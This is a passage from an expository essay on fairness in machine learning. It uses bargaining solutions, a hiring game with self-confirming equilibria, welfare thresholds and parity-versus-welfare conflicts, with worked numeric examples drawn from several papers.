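All three solutions start from the disagreement point, so all three gave the candidate a wage of 0.6. Whether that wage is a problem depends on what the solution is for. Kıbrıs distinguishes predicting what rational bargainers will agree on, which was Nash's aim, from recommending a deal, as an arbitrator might. As a prediction, a low wage for someone with poor alternatives is quite plausible. Lahiri (1988), in *Monotonicity with Respect to the Disagreement Point and A New Solution*, treats it as intuitive that a party should get more when its disagreement payoff rises.

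It is much less clear that a fair arbitrator should recommend the same wage. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes Rawls's requirement that the conditions for a fair agreement "must eliminate the bargaining advantages" that build up in any society over time. Rawls rejected giving people shares according to their "threat advantage". In the hiring example, the firm's threat to walk away is much stronger than the candidate's, so equal gains give the firm a higher payoff.

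If a deal doesn't benefit both parties, one of them will refuse it. This is a reason to keep the wage below 1, where the firm still benefits, but not a reason to equalize the gains by setting it at 0.6 instead of 0.9.

A better defence is that the firm did not cause the candidate's need, and perhaps society as a whole should relieve it through taxes and benefits. A fair employer would then only have to share what the two parties create together. This division of responsibility is reasonable if the benefits exist, but it assumes that the outside options did not result from unfair treatment.

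Suppose the candidate's other offer is only 0.2 because other firms discriminate. The firm pays this candidate 0.6, although an equally good worker would cost it 1. Its payoff rises from 1 to 1.4 because its competitors discriminate, even if it is not prejudiced itself. Fish and Stark make the related criticism that existing fairness definitions neglect workers who employers believe have poor outside options. Their examples include stay-at-home caregivers and people who work in fast food or package delivery.

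A poor outside option can also lower a person's share indirectly. Someone who has little to fall back on has good reason to avoid risks, and Kıbrıs notes that under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions a party does better when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. In the tariff example, changing the country's payoff from t to √t can be interpreted as making the country more risk-averse, and it lowers the tariff from 0.50 to 0.33 or 0.38.

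An advantage in bargaining can be fair. A candidate may have better offers because they spent years learning a rare skill, and most people would expect this to raise their wage. Chen and Hooker make a more modest claim than Rawls, that an unfair starting point can produce an unfair outcome even if the bargaining itself is rational. A designer who uses equal gains therefore has to defend the starting point separately. If they can't, maximising the smaller payoff among acceptable deals is safer.

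### Groups that share one predictor

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) applies bargaining theory to groups that have to share one predictive model. A model that fits one group well may fit another badly, so the designer has to compromise. The paper treats each group as a bargainer whose utility is higher when its average prediction loss is lower. The disagreement point is a simple baseline model, such as one that predicts the average income for everyone. No one actually negotiates, and no group can insist on the baseline.

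They measure how well a model serves a group by its relative improvement:

ρ = (L₀ − L) / (L₀ − Lₘᵢₙ)

L₀ is the group's loss under the baseline, L is its loss under the shared model, and Lₘᵢₙ is its loss under the best available model for that group alone. ρ is the share of the possible improvement that the shared model achieves. If the three losses are 10, 7 and 6, the shared model achieves 3 of the 4 possible units of improvement, so ρ is 75 per cent. Han and colleagues choose the model that makes the lowest ρ across the groups as high as possible.

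This is a version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Like the variant Kıbrıs mentions, it counts a group's best model even if that model would leave another group below the baseline. With two groups, both get the same fraction. With more than two, no solution can satisfy all four of Kalai and Smorodinsky's axioms, so Han and colleagues weaken the monotonicity axiom and use leximin to break ties.

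They show that other methods of training for the worst-off group also correspond to bargaining solutions. In the table, regret is a group's loss under the shared model minus its loss under its own best model.

| Training method | Compares each group's loss with | Bargaining solution |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the highest loss | nothing | Rawlsian (maximin) |
| Maximise the smallest gain | the baseline | Egalitarian |
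| Minimise the highest regret | the group's best model | Equal loss |
| Maximise the smallest relative improvement | both | Kalai-Smorodinsky |

Han and colleagues prove that their method leaves no group with a higher loss than it has under the baseline, provided that the baseline is one of the models the designer can choose. Choosing the baseline would give every group a ρ of 0, so the model with the highest minimum ρ cannot give any group less than 0. The same reasoning applies to maximising the smallest gain, but not to minimising the highest regret, which can make a group worse off than the baseline.

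This guarantee protects a group only relative to the baseline, so if the baseline predicts the same income for everyone, a group could still lose a lot compared with the model already in use. Han and colleagues allow an existing model to serve as the baseline if it has a clear interpretation, but they advise against using one that is already a compromise between the groups. They accept that changing the baseline changes the bargaining problem, as changing the outside options did in the hiring game.

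### Incomes in North Dakota

Han and colleagues tested the methods on data about full-time workers from the 2018 American Community Survey. In one test, they predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age alone. Minimising the highest regret gave relative improvements of −74 per cent for white workers and 82 per cent for non-white workers. Maximising the smallest relative improvement gave 57 per cent for both groups.

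The first result is so uneven because age is about ten times as useful for predicting non-white workers' incomes as for predicting white workers' incomes. If the largest possible improvement for white workers is 1 unit, it is about 10 units for non-white workers. White workers end up 1.74 units short of their best result and non-white workers about 1.8 units short, so their regrets are nearly equal. But white workers had only 1 unit to gain, so a model that ignored age would have served them better. Requiring equal absolute gains would instead limit non-white workers to a gain of at most 1 unit, about a tenth of what they could gain.

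Compared with minimising the highest regret, equal percentages improve the average result for white workers by 1.31 units but worsen it for non-white workers by about 2.5. If a unit of error does as much harm in either group, non-white workers lose more per person than white workers gain. The case for equal percentages is stronger if we have no good reason to think that units of error are comparable between the groups.

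Groups in the data often differed greatly in predictability. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of state, grouping (by sex or race) and a single predictive feature, and divided one group's largest possible improvement by the other's. This ratio fell outside 0.8 to 1.25 in 73 per cent of cases, and in 26 per cent one group could gain more than twice as much as the other.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for realistic models, which use more than one feature. When Han and colleagues used all four features in California, the ratio was 1.22 for sex and 1.14 for race. In North Dakota it was still 0.53 for sex and 0.32 for race, so the difference remained there.

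Relative improvement is also hard to estimate when a group has little to gain, because the calculation divides by a number close to zero. A small sampling error could then make the group seem badly served and lead the designer to sacrifice accuracy elsewhere for almost no benefit. Han and colleagues' error bound weakens as the smallest possible improvement shrinks.

Chen and Hooker's more basic objection to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is that it can favour people whose welfare is easy to improve. For example, it might give medical resources to people with colds so that they reach the same fraction of their possible health as patients with kidney failure. They ask why the potential someone has by luck should determine their fair share.

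The objection applies to prediction too. Suppose two groups have a baseline loss of 10, but the available data could reduce it to 2 for one group and only to 9 for the other. If each group gets half of its possible improvement, their losses are 6 and 9.5. The criterion counts them as equally well served, even though the second group's loss may be high because nobody collected useful data about it. Han and colleagues recommend their criterion when groups differ a lot in how predictable they are, but do not claim that it is always best. They suggest that designers choose a method by deciding which axioms matter most.

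Their utilities also measure predictive accuracy, and predicting someone's income more accurately does not raise their wage or well-being. If a lender learns that an applicant earns less than it thought, its prediction improves, but the applicant may lose the loan. The census results therefore show how to share accuracy between groups, but not whether the people in those groups would be better off.

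## Can a welfare threshold rule out blatant unfairness?

A welfare threshold can rule out what Fish and Stark call blatant unfairness if it applies to each person's payoff. A threshold on the average payoff cannot, because in their hiring game the average is the same whether the firm pays a decent wage or nothing. Even with an individual threshold, someone has to decide how much is enough, a shortage of jobs can make the threshold impossible to meet, and an outcome that meets it may still be unfair.

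### Two equally able candidates

In the earlier baseline example, the candidate's alternatives really were poor. Fish and Stark are more interested in what happens when people merely believe this. In their scenario A, the firm and the candidate both think the candidate could find little other work, or only work at lower wages. The firm therefore makes a low offer, which the candidate accepts. Since the candidate never looks elsewhere, neither finds out whether they were right.

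Scenario B has the same job and an equally qualified candidate, but the firm and the candidate both believe that the candidate has many alternatives, so the firm quickly offers a higher wage. The scenarios differ only in what people believe about the market, but the first candidate ends up much worse off. Fish and Stark conclude that the firm treats the first candidate as "lesser than" the second. They admit that no hard evidence could prove this unfair. A reader has to share their view of social equality, or at least the intuition that nobody should put up with such treatment.

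A false belief of this kind can also become true. If every firm believes that nobody else would pay the candidate well, every firm makes a low offer, and the candidate then has no good alternative.

The scenarios are thought experiments, and Fish and Stark think it would be extremely difficult to find a real case in which only the beliefs differ. But there is good evidence for one part of scenario A. In *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*, Jäger, Roth and colleagues (2024) compared German workers' beliefs about their outside options with objective benchmarks. Workers whose wages would change by 10 per cent if they switched employers expected a change of only 1 per cent. For example, someone who earns €3,000 a month and could earn €3,300 elsewhere would expect about €3,030. Workers in low-paying firms underestimated what other firms paid.

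In an earlier version of the study, Jäger, Roth and colleagues (2021) also describe a model in which such beliefs keep overly pessimistic workers in low-wage jobs. These findings are about workers' beliefs, but Scenario A also needs a firm that expects the candidate to have poor alternatives.

### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which each player does best given correct beliefs about what the others would do in every situation. This doesn't fit scenario A if the beliefs are false. Fish and Stark therefore use a weaker concept from Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. A self-confirming equilibrium has to meet two conditions:

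- Each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others.
- Those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens when the players follow their strategies.

Players' beliefs about situations that never arise can be completely wrong, and even if they repeat the game many times, they never see anything that contradicts those beliefs. Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, but not every self-confirming equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

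In the hiring game, an accepted wage of w gives the firm 2 − w and the candidate w − 1. If the candidate rejects the offer, the market determines the replacement wage, which the firm would have to pay someone else, and the alternative wage, which the candidate would earn at another firm. If the candidate accepts, nobody observes either wage.

In Proposition 3.1, a firm offers exactly what it thinks the candidate could earn elsewhere, and the candidate accepts. This is a self-confirming equilibrium if the firm believes a replacement would cost at least as much as its offer, and the candidate believes no other firm would pay more.

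Suppose the firm thinks the candidate could earn 0.4 elsewhere and that a replacement would cost 1.4. The candidate expects to earn only 0.3 elsewhere. The firm offers 0.4, the lowest wage it thinks the candidate would accept, to avoid paying more for a replacement. The candidate accepts because 0.4 is more than 0.3. The firm gets 1.6 and the candidate gets −0.6. The candidate's true alternative wage might be 1.6, but neither of them will ever learn this.

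The proposition's conditions do not include the true market wages, so any offer from 0 to 3 can be part of a self-confirming equilibrium, whatever those wages are. This includes scenario B, where the firm might offer 1.5 because it thinks a replacement's wage and the candidate's alternative wage are both 1.5. Each party then gets 0.5.

### The same offer with a different result

Proposition 3.2 describes an equilibrium in which everyone's beliefs are correct and the candidate could earn at least as much elsewhere as the firm would pay a replacement. The firm offers no more than the replacement's wage, and the candidate accepts only offers that at least match what they could earn elsewhere.

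In the table, the true replacement wage is 1.4 and the true alternative wage is 1.6 in every row. (The numbers are not from the paper.)

| Case | Offer | What the firm thinks the candidate could earn elsewhere | Candidate's response | Firm's payoff | Candidate's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 0.4 | 0.4 | accepts | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Same offer, correct beliefs | 0.4 | 1.6 | rejects | 0.6 | 0.6 |
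| Scenario B | 1.5 | 1.5 | accepts | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The firm offers 0.4 in each of the first two rows. In the second row the offer does no harm, because the candidate knows that another firm would pay 1.6 and takes that job instead. Fish and Stark infer that no definition of fairness based only on the firm's decision rule can distinguish these two cases. This is a problem for the parity criteria and individual fairness, which depend on the decision rule and the people it applies to, but not on what those people believe about other employers.

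Fish and Stark also use this result to argue that the firm is not wholly to blame for scenario A, since the same behaviour is harmless when beliefs are different. This argument is less convincing because no strategy that seems reasonable to the candidate would improve the outcome, whereas the firm could raise its offer from 0.4 to 1.5 and still have a positive payoff.

### What makes an outcome blatantly unfair?

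By Definition 3.3, an equilibrium is blatantly unfair to one of two parties if that party's payoff is zero or negative and there is another equilibrium in which both parties have positive payoffs. Fish and Stark do not try to define fairness itself. They compare their approach with that of earlier privacy researchers, who defined "blatant non-privacy" without defining privacy.

The definition uses an absolute level of welfare, so treating everyone equally badly doesn't satisfy it. It doesn't depend on whether a candidate deserves a better wage or belongs to a protected group, so applying it requires no data on race or sex. A firm can also be the victim if it pays a wage of 2 or more.

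In this game, the second half of the definition is always satisfied because a better equilibrium exists. Any wage between 1 and 2 gives both parties a positive payoff, and by Proposition 3.1 any such wage can be part of a self-confirming equilibrium. Every equilibrium that leaves the candidate with a payoff of zero or less is therefore blatantly unfair.

This is true even if the firm's beliefs are correct. Suppose the replacement wage and the alternative wage are both 0.5, and everyone knows it. The firm can guarantee itself at least 1.5 by offering 0.5 or less, whether or not the candidate accepts. The two payoffs add up to 1 either way, so the candidate gets −0.5 at best. If only Nash equilibria counted, no equilibrium would be better for the candidate, and the low wage would not be blatantly unfair. But there is a better self-confirming equilibrium, in which the firm wrongly believes that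 market wages are 1.5, offers that much and never discovers its mistake.

Fish and Stark acknowledge that this may seem counterintuitive. They do not suggest that firms should deceive themselves, and they say the right response might be to change market conditions. They also accept that the choice of equilibrium concept has moral consequences, and that a small change to a game can create or remove the equilibrium that a verdict depends on. A critic could fairly say that an outcome is not a real alternative if it requires the firm to be wrong. The definition is more persuasive when the candidate's bad outcome depends on a false belief, as in scenario A.

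### A wage of zero for everyone

Suppose the firm offers every candidate a wage of 0, and they all accept because they expect nothing better. Every candidate has a payoff of −1. Corollary 3.5 says that this blatantly unfair rule satisfies all of the following:

- Statistical parity, because every group gets the same offers.
- Equalized odds, because this is also true among candidates with the same label.
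- Sufficiency, which requires that people who get the same decision have the same distribution of true labels in every group. Every candidate here creates the same surplus, so Fish and Stark give them all the same label. (Despite its name, this criterion has nothing to do with having enough.)
- Individual fairness, because no two candidates get different offers.

The rule also passes the tests economists use for discrimination. The firm shows no taste-based discrimination, meaning dislike of a group, because its offer does not depend on group membership. It shows no statistical discrimination either, because that would require a real difference between the groups' average productivity.

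Proposition 3.4 extends the argument to any two-player game of this kind that has a blatantly unfair equilibrium. For most of the criteria, the proof gives every candidate the same bad treatment. That would usually violate sufficiency if the candidates had different labels, so in that case the proof assigns a different decision to each label. For example, a firm could offer 0 to every less skilled candidate and 1.5 to every more skilled one. The offer then reveals a candidate's skill exactly, so knowing their group adds no information.

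As Fish and Stark say, this is not a difficult result, because one can choose the other candidates' treatment almost freely in the proof. It shows that the criteria permit blatant unfairness, not that they cause it or make it more likely. A bank that refuses every applicant also satisfies parity criteria, but its interest in profit normally rules that out. In the hiring game, however, a wage of 0 gives the firm its highest possible payoff, 2, so the firm has an incentive to use the bad rule, which the parity criteria permit.

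Fish and Stark concede that a welfare approach such as maximin would do better here, and they describe their own definition similarly, as "insisting that welfare be past a certain threshold". They do not examine which kinds of threshold would work.

### Three thresholds

The calculations in this part, which are not in Fish and Stark's paper, test three thresholds on the hiring game: one on the average payoff, one on an average that gives extra weight to low payoffs, and one on each party's payoff. For the second, the table adds 1 to each payoff and takes the square root before averaging, as Heidari and colleagues' measure does with benefits when the exponent α is 0.5. Adding 1 is necessary because payoffs can be as low as −1, and negative numbers have no real square root.

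| Accepted wage | Firm's payoff | Candidate's payoff | Average payoff | Average square root of payoff plus 1 | Blatantly unfair to the candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.866 | yes |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.144 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.207 | yes |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.219 | no |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.225 | no |

A threshold on the average payoff fails because a threshold of 0.5 or less excludes no accepted wage, while a higher one excludes the even split too. A higher threshold could also allow a bad outcome in which the candidate rejects the offer. For example, if the firm could then find someone else to work for nothing, and the candidate could only break even at another firm, the firm would get 2 and the candidate 0, an average of 1.

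The average square root does respond to inequality, but a threshold on this average must be very high to rule out unfair wages. To exclude every wage of 1 or less, the threshold has to be above 1.207, and the maximum possible score is 1.225. A threshold of 1.1, about 90 per cent of the maximum, still allows a wage of 0.32. The effect of a threshold also depends on the constant added to each payoff. If the designer adds 2 instead of 1, every accepted wage scores at least 1.5, so a threshold of 1.21 excludes none of them.

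The earlier bound showed that a threshold on an average protects each candidate less when there are more candidates. If a firm hires 100 people and pays 99 of them 1.5 and the other nothing, the average score over the 100 pairs of firm and worker is 1.221, which is above 1.207. To guarantee that nobody gets a wage of 1 or less, the threshold would have to be within 0.0002 of the maximum.

Requiring each payoff to be positive always rules out blatant unfairness, because an equilibrium can only be blatantly unfair to someone whose payoff is zero or negative. This holds regardless of how many candidates there are or how much other people gain.

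Choosing the equilibrium with the highest minimum payoff also rules out blatant unfairness in any two-player game. If some equilibrium gives both parties a positive payoff, the highest minimum must be positive too. If there is no such equilibrium, nothing counts as blatantly unfair. Maximising an average square root does not always rule out blatant unfairness. It would choose the even split in the hiring game, but another game might have only two equilibria, one that gives the parties 8 and −0.5 and one that gives them 0.5 each. The rule would choose the first, which is blatantly unfair, because it scores 1.85 and the second scores 1.22.

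The individual threshold and maximin can still lead to different wages. A wage of 1.01 passes the threshold, although the candidate gets only 0.01 of the surplus and the firm gets 0.99. Many people would call that unfair, and Fish and Stark never claim that an outcome is fair just because it is not blatantly unfair. Maximin gives the candidate much more, but it depends on a view about how to divide the surplus, which the definition of blatant unfairness does not require.

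### Who decides where zero is?

The threshold of zero is meaningful only if zero separates acceptable payoffs from unacceptable ones. Fish and Stark assume that some payoffs are acceptable to a party and some are not, that every acceptable payoff is higher than every unacceptable one, and that both parties agree where the line is for each of them. They then adjust the scale so that the line is at zero. If the firm instead used salary as the candidate's payoff, a wage of 0.4 would be positive even though it leaves the candidate in need.

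Ordinary measures of utility often don't put zero where a threshold of "more than zero" needs it. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, describe a cancer treatment and measure outcomes in years of healthy life lost. A patient cured without side effects has a utility of 0, an untreated patient −0.4, and a patient with serious side effects −0.8. These numbers work for comparing treatments, but nobody can have a positive utility on this scale, so the threshold would reject even a drug that cured everyone without side effects.

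If the candidate in the hiring game needs a wage of 1.3 but the analyst assumes 1, a wage of 1.2 passes the test and leaves the candidate in need. The definition can also protect a person less when their needs are greater. If the candidate needs 2.1, no wage is acceptable to both parties, because the firm breaks even at 2. No equilibrium is then blatantly unfair to the candidate, even one with a wage of 0, unless the wider market offers something better. Under an individual threshold without the clause about alternatives, this candidate would still count as not having enough.

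Sufficientarianism is the philosophical view that everyone should have enough. In *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026) say that anyone who holds it has to answer two questions, "enough of what?" and "what is enough?". They find the literature "remarkably elusive" about how to choose the threshold, apart from some appeals to an impartial observer, general criteria or fair democratic procedures.

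Their own proposal is to choose the threshold by vote. They assume that each voter has a preferred threshold and likes other thresholds less the further they are from it. Nobody then has a reason to misstate their preference under some voting rules, including simple majority voting with an odd number of voters. If the threshold is a single number, the majority winner is the median of the voters' preferred thresholds. When five people prefer wages of 0.8, 1, 1.1, 1.3 and 2, the threshold is 1.1, and it stays at 1.1 if the last voter asks for 3 instead.

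Basili and colleagues also allow a threshold to consist of several alternatives. A job might be good enough if it has either a high wage or a moderate wage with secure hours. This is useful when people need more than money, although everyone still faces the same list of alternatives. In Fish and Stark's model, what is acceptable can differ from person to person, which makes the model more sensitive to people's needs but harder for a regulator to apply. Setting the threshold by vote also makes it depend on who can vote. Employers would probably choose a lower threshold than job applicants would.

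The hiring game avoids some of these difficulties because the firm and the candidate know what a given wage is worth to each other, even if they are wrong about the market. Fish and Stark prove their results only for games in which the players know each other's payoffs. A real employer often doesn't know what wage an applicant needs, and Fish and Stark leave such cases for future work.

### Outcomes and offers

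Since the same offer can have a good or a bad result, a threshold meant to detect blatant unfairness has to apply to what people end up with. Heidari and colleagues' basic benefit function uses only labels and predictions, so it would give the same score to scenario A and the harmless case in the earlier table. An auditor would also need to know whether the candidate accepted the offer, and what they earned if they declined.

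A regulator could still protect candidates with a rule about offers, such as a ban on wages of 1 or less. Fish and Stark do not discuss this, but it follows from the definition of a self-confirming equilibrium. A candidate who accepts a wage above 1 has a positive payoff. A candidate who rejects such an offer learns what the market pays, so at equilibrium their beliefs about it must be correct, and they would reject the offer only if they could earn at least as much elsewhere.

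The ban is stricter than necessary because it also forbids low offers that candidates can safely ignore. It also depends on the firm still making an offer, and a real firm might decide not to hire at all. Many algorithms have no equivalent rule. Because a hiring score is not a wage, we could infer very little from a minimum score about how well off the applicants will be.

### More than two parties

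With many candidates, helping one person may hurt another, so Fish and Stark extend the definition. An equilibrium is blatantly unfair to someone with a zero or negative payoff if another equilibrium would give that person a positive payoff while leaving everyone else either at least as well off as before or still with a positive payoff.

Suppose two candidates have payoffs of −1 and 0.9. If another equilibrium gives them 0.2 and 0.1, and nobody else loses, the first outcome is blatantly unfair. The second candidate's loss does not count against the change because their payoff is still above zero. This seems reasonable when one person's basic needs are at stake. But an outcome would also be blatantly unfair under this definition if the alternative raised one person from 0 to 0.01 and lowered a hundred others from 0.9 to 0.01. This problem is close to Harsanyi's complaint about maximin. Fish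 and Stark mention other possible extensions, such as requiring everyone to have a positive payoff in the alternative equilibrium, and do not defend this one as the best.

They also express the idea as a welfare function. A set of payoffs A is at least as good as a set B if everyone with a negative payoff in B gets at least as much in A, and everyone with a positive payoff in B also has a positive payoff in A. This is not a social welfare function in the sense used so far, because it does not rank every pair of outcomes. If two candidates compete for one job, for example, it does not rank payoffs of 0.5 and −1 against payoffs of −1 and 0.5.

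Maximin no longer guarantees success when there are more than two parties. Suppose one equilibrium gives three people −1, −0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them −1, 0.5 and 0.5. The first is blatantly unfair to the second person, but the minimum is −1 in both, so maximin is indifferent. Leximin chooses the better equilibrium because it goes on to compare the second-lowest payoffs. It does this in every such case. Moving to the alternative equilibrium lifts at least one person above zero and pushes nobody below it, and those who remain at or below zero get no less than before. (This argument is not in the paper either.)

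Scarcity is a bigger problem. Fish and Stark imagine a firm that is the only employer and has fewer jobs than candidates. It offers each candidate either a wage of 1.5 or nothing. If there are 60 jobs for 100 candidates, the 60 who are hired have a payoff of 0.5 and the other 40 have −1. Hiring one of the 40 would mean rejecting one of the 60, whose payoff would fall to −1, so no rejection is blatantly unfair as long as the firm fills every job. But 40 people are below the threshold, and no hiring rule can reduce that number.

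Neither maximin nor leximin helps to decide who should get the jobs, because every choice of 60 people produces the same list of payoffs. Fish and Stark call this the "natural" setting for group fairness, where parity criteria at least give some guidance on how to distribute the rejections. But they think it may be a better argument for changing the situation through policy. If there were as many firms as candidates, everyone could again have a share of a surplus, and a low wage could be blatantly unfair.

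### Thresholds for groups

Researchers on algorithmic fairness have proposed sufficientarian criteria too, but they usually apply them to groups. Baumann and colleagues require that every group's expected utility be at least t:

E(U | J = j, A = a) ≥ t for every group a

U is a decision subject's utility, and A is the group they belong to. J is a feature, such as medical need, that gives some people a stronger claim than others, so the criterion compares only people with the same claim j. Inequality between groups is acceptable if every group reaches the threshold t. Baumann and colleagues also suggest letting the threshold differ between groups, which could require equal utilities but prevent levelling down of the better-off group.

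The test uses an average within each group, so it has the same weakness as the average payoff in the hiring game. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) call the test a naive version of sufficientarianism. They describe a group that passes even though 95 per cent of its members are below the threshold, because the other 5 per cent are far above it.

Something similar could happen in the hiring game. If a firm pays 95 members of a group 0.96 and the other five 1.9, the group's average payoff is positive (0.007), but 95 people do not have enough. If the firm pays 95 members of another group 1.02 and the other five nothing, the average payoff is −0.031, so that group fails although nearly all its members have enough.

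Hertweck and colleagues prefer to count the people who reach the threshold. They first ask what share of the whole population reaches it, and then whether the share is the same in every group. The second test is necessary because even if 95 per cent of people have enough, the remaining 5 per cent might all come from the same group.

Requiring equal shares brings back the levelling-down problem, since a designer could meet the requirement by lowering the share in every group. Hertweck and colleagues therefore consider an alternative, based on work by Mittelstadt and colleagues, that requires a minimum share of each group, such as 90 per cent, to reach the threshold. The blatant unfairness standard is stricter in that a single badly treated candidate is enough to violate it, but more lenient in that it allows such treatment when any improvement for that candidate would push someone else below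 zero.

Counting is also useful when not everyone can have enough. Hertweck and colleagues repeat an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive but only 40 units are available. If everyone got four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight.

However, a simple count does not measure how far below the threshold people are. With the same money, a firm could raise ten wages from 0.95 to 1.05, or one wage from 0.05 to 1.05. The first option does better on a count because ten people cross the line instead of one, but it reduces the total shortfall below 1 by only 0.5, while the second reduces it by 0.95. Basili and colleagues note that some sufficientarians reject counting as a guide to policy, and they define two rankings that use shortfalls instead. One minimises the average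 shortfall, which favours the second option here. The other minimises the largest shortfall first, then the second largest, and so on, which gives absolute priority to whoever is furthest from having enough.

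## Do welfare measures and parity rules agree?

A rule that maximises welfare sometimes satisfies a parity criterion, but is not guaranteed to. Liang and Lu proved that a broad class of welfare standards conflicts with each of the main parity criteria in at least some populations. Hu and Chen showed that a stricter parity requirement can hurt both groups it compares. The case for welfare is strongest when a parity rule harms some people and helps nobody, but most conflicts are harder to resolve because someone gains from parity.

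### A hospital that can observe only group membership

In Liang and Lu's example, a hospital has to decide which patients to treat, but it can observe only which of two equally large groups each patient belongs to. A share δ of group 1 needs treatment, and the same share of group 0 does not. A patient's utility is 1 if the decision is right for them and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose δ is 0.8 and each group has 100 people, so that 80 people in group 1 and 20 in group 0 need treatment. The hospital calculates each group's average utility, takes its square root so that inequality between the groups lowers the score, and averages the two results.

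| Rule | Right decisions in group 1 | Right decisions in group 0 | People in need who get treatment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all of group 1 and none of group 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 of 100 | 0.894 |
| Treat a random half of each group | 50 | 50 | 50 of 100 | 0.707 |
| Treat everyone | 80 | 20 | 100 of 100 | 0.671 |

The first rule maximises welfare, but it violates equalized odds as badly as possible, because it treats everyone in group 1 who needs treatment and nobody in group 0 who does. The hospital cannot tell the members of a group apart, so it can satisfy equalized odds only by treating the same share of both groups, and the best share is a half. Even if the hospital allowed treatment rates among equally ill patients to differ by 99 percentage points between the groups, it would still have to reject the first rule, under which they differ by 100.

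Liang and Lu add that the loss from equalized odds grows as the welfare designer becomes more averse to inequality. This is true of some rules but not all. Treating everyone is worth the same as giving each group a utility of 0.5 if the designer is indifferent to inequality, but only 0.45 with the square-root function. Treating half of each group is worth 0.5 in both cases because it leaves the groups equal.

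Under the first rule, the hospital makes 80 right decisions in each group, so the groups are equal by a standard based on group welfare. Equalized odds instead compares patients with the same need. The 20 people in group 0 who need treatment have no chance of getting it, and 20 people in group 1 get a treatment they don't need. Both sets of patients would be better off if the hospital tossed a coin.

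Better information would remove this conflict. If a test identified everyone who needed treatment, treating exactly those people would maximise welfare and satisfy equalized odds. This policy would still violate statistical parity, since more people in group 1 are ill. The conflict also disappears if unnecessary treatment does little harm. If it left a patient with a utility above 0.75 instead of 0, the hospital would maximise welfare by treating everyone, which would satisfy both parity criteria.

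### What the general result covers

Proposition 1 extends the example to two large classes of designers. Designers in the first class maximise some measure of accuracy subject to equalized odds, equal false negative rates, equal false positive rates or statistical parity. Those in the second maximise welfare, measured by any increasing function that does not favour inequality. For any pair of designers, one from each class, there is some population for which they choose different rules.

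Welfare measures and parity rules can still agree, as Liang and Lu point out. If the same share δ of each group needed treatment, treating everyone would maximise welfare and satisfy equalized odds. The proposition does not establish how common disagreement is. Its proof uses a population like the one above, in which the designer knows only each person's group, and few real decision makers know so little.

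The result also requires that people with different labels want different decisions. Sick people benefit from treatment and healthy people do not, so the hospital meets this condition. A lender may not meet it, because every applicant may want the loan. In Heidari and colleagues' framework, for example, maximising welfare alone gives everyone the favourable prediction, which satisfies all four parity criteria.

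Liang and Lu conclude that a choice behind the veil of ignorance cannot justify parity in general, so parity needs "novel justifications", though they do not conclude that it is a mistake. They also suggest a formula that covers both approaches, in which the designer maximises the value of the decisions minus a penalty for unfairness. For a parity constraint, the penalty is zero when a rule satisfies the constraint and infinite otherwise. For the welfare approach, the penalty is gradual and equals the amount by which inequality between the groups lowers the score. In the hospital example, that penalty is 0.036 for treating everyone and zero for the welfare-maximising rule. A designer could also use a penalty that increases gradually as a parity gap widens.

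### The welfare weights behind a classifier

Hu and Chen start from an ordinary classifier and ask what view of welfare would lead to the same decisions. They imagine a planner who has a limited number of favourable decisions to give out and maximises

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The weight wᵢ is how much person i's utility counts. Hu and Chen prove that any set of decisions a classifier makes is optimal for the planner under some set of weights. If the resource is divisible, each person's weight is inversely proportional to what they would gain from a little more of it.

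Suppose a lender with money for one loan gives it to an applicant who gains 1 unit of utility and refuses another who would have gained 4. A planner would make the same choice only if they gave the first applicant's utility at least four times as much weight as the second's.

Such weights exist for any set of decisions, even those of a lender who refuses everyone from one ethnic group. Showing that a classifier maximises welfare under some weights therefore does not justify it. The weights are more useful for criticism. If a lender's decisions maximise welfare only when some applicants count a quarter as much as others, the lender should have to explain why.

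The reverse does not always work, because a given type of classifier may be unable to make the decisions a planner prefers. Hu and Chen describe an algorithm that lists every set of decisions a linear classifier could make. The number of steps grows roughly as nᵈ × d for n people and d features, which is manageable with three features but not with thirty.

### How a stricter constraint can hurt both groups

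For their main result, Hu and Chen measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who get the favourable decision. Their classifier is a support vector machine, which draws a boundary through the data and gives everyone on one side the favourable decision. A person's score reflects their distance from the boundary and is positive on the favourable side. The fairness constraint sets a limit, ε, on how strongly scores vary with group membership, so a lower ε is stricter. With two groups of equal size, this amounts to limiting the difference between their average scores.

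However, a decision depends only on whether a score is above zero. The averages can therefore move closer together without anyone in the disadvantaged group getting a better decision, as these invented scores show:

| Constraint | Scores in group 1 | Scores in group 2 | Difference between averages | Favourable decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 3.0 and 0.2 | 0.2 and −2.0 | 2.5 | 2 in group 1, 1 in group 2 |
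| Stricter | 1.5 and −0.1 | −0.1 and −0.5 | 1.0 | 1 in group 1, 0 in group 2 |

The difference falls by more than half, but each group loses a favourable decision.

In Hu and Chen's analysis, most small reductions in ε move the decision boundary without anyone crossing it, so the classifier fits the data less well and the applicants gain nothing. At certain values of ε, someone does cross. If that person loses a favourable decision, their group is worse off and the other group is no better off. A series of such crossings can leave both groups worse off. A decision maker who always prefers the classifier with the smaller ε therefore violates the Pareto principle, which requires us to prefer one option to another if everyone does.

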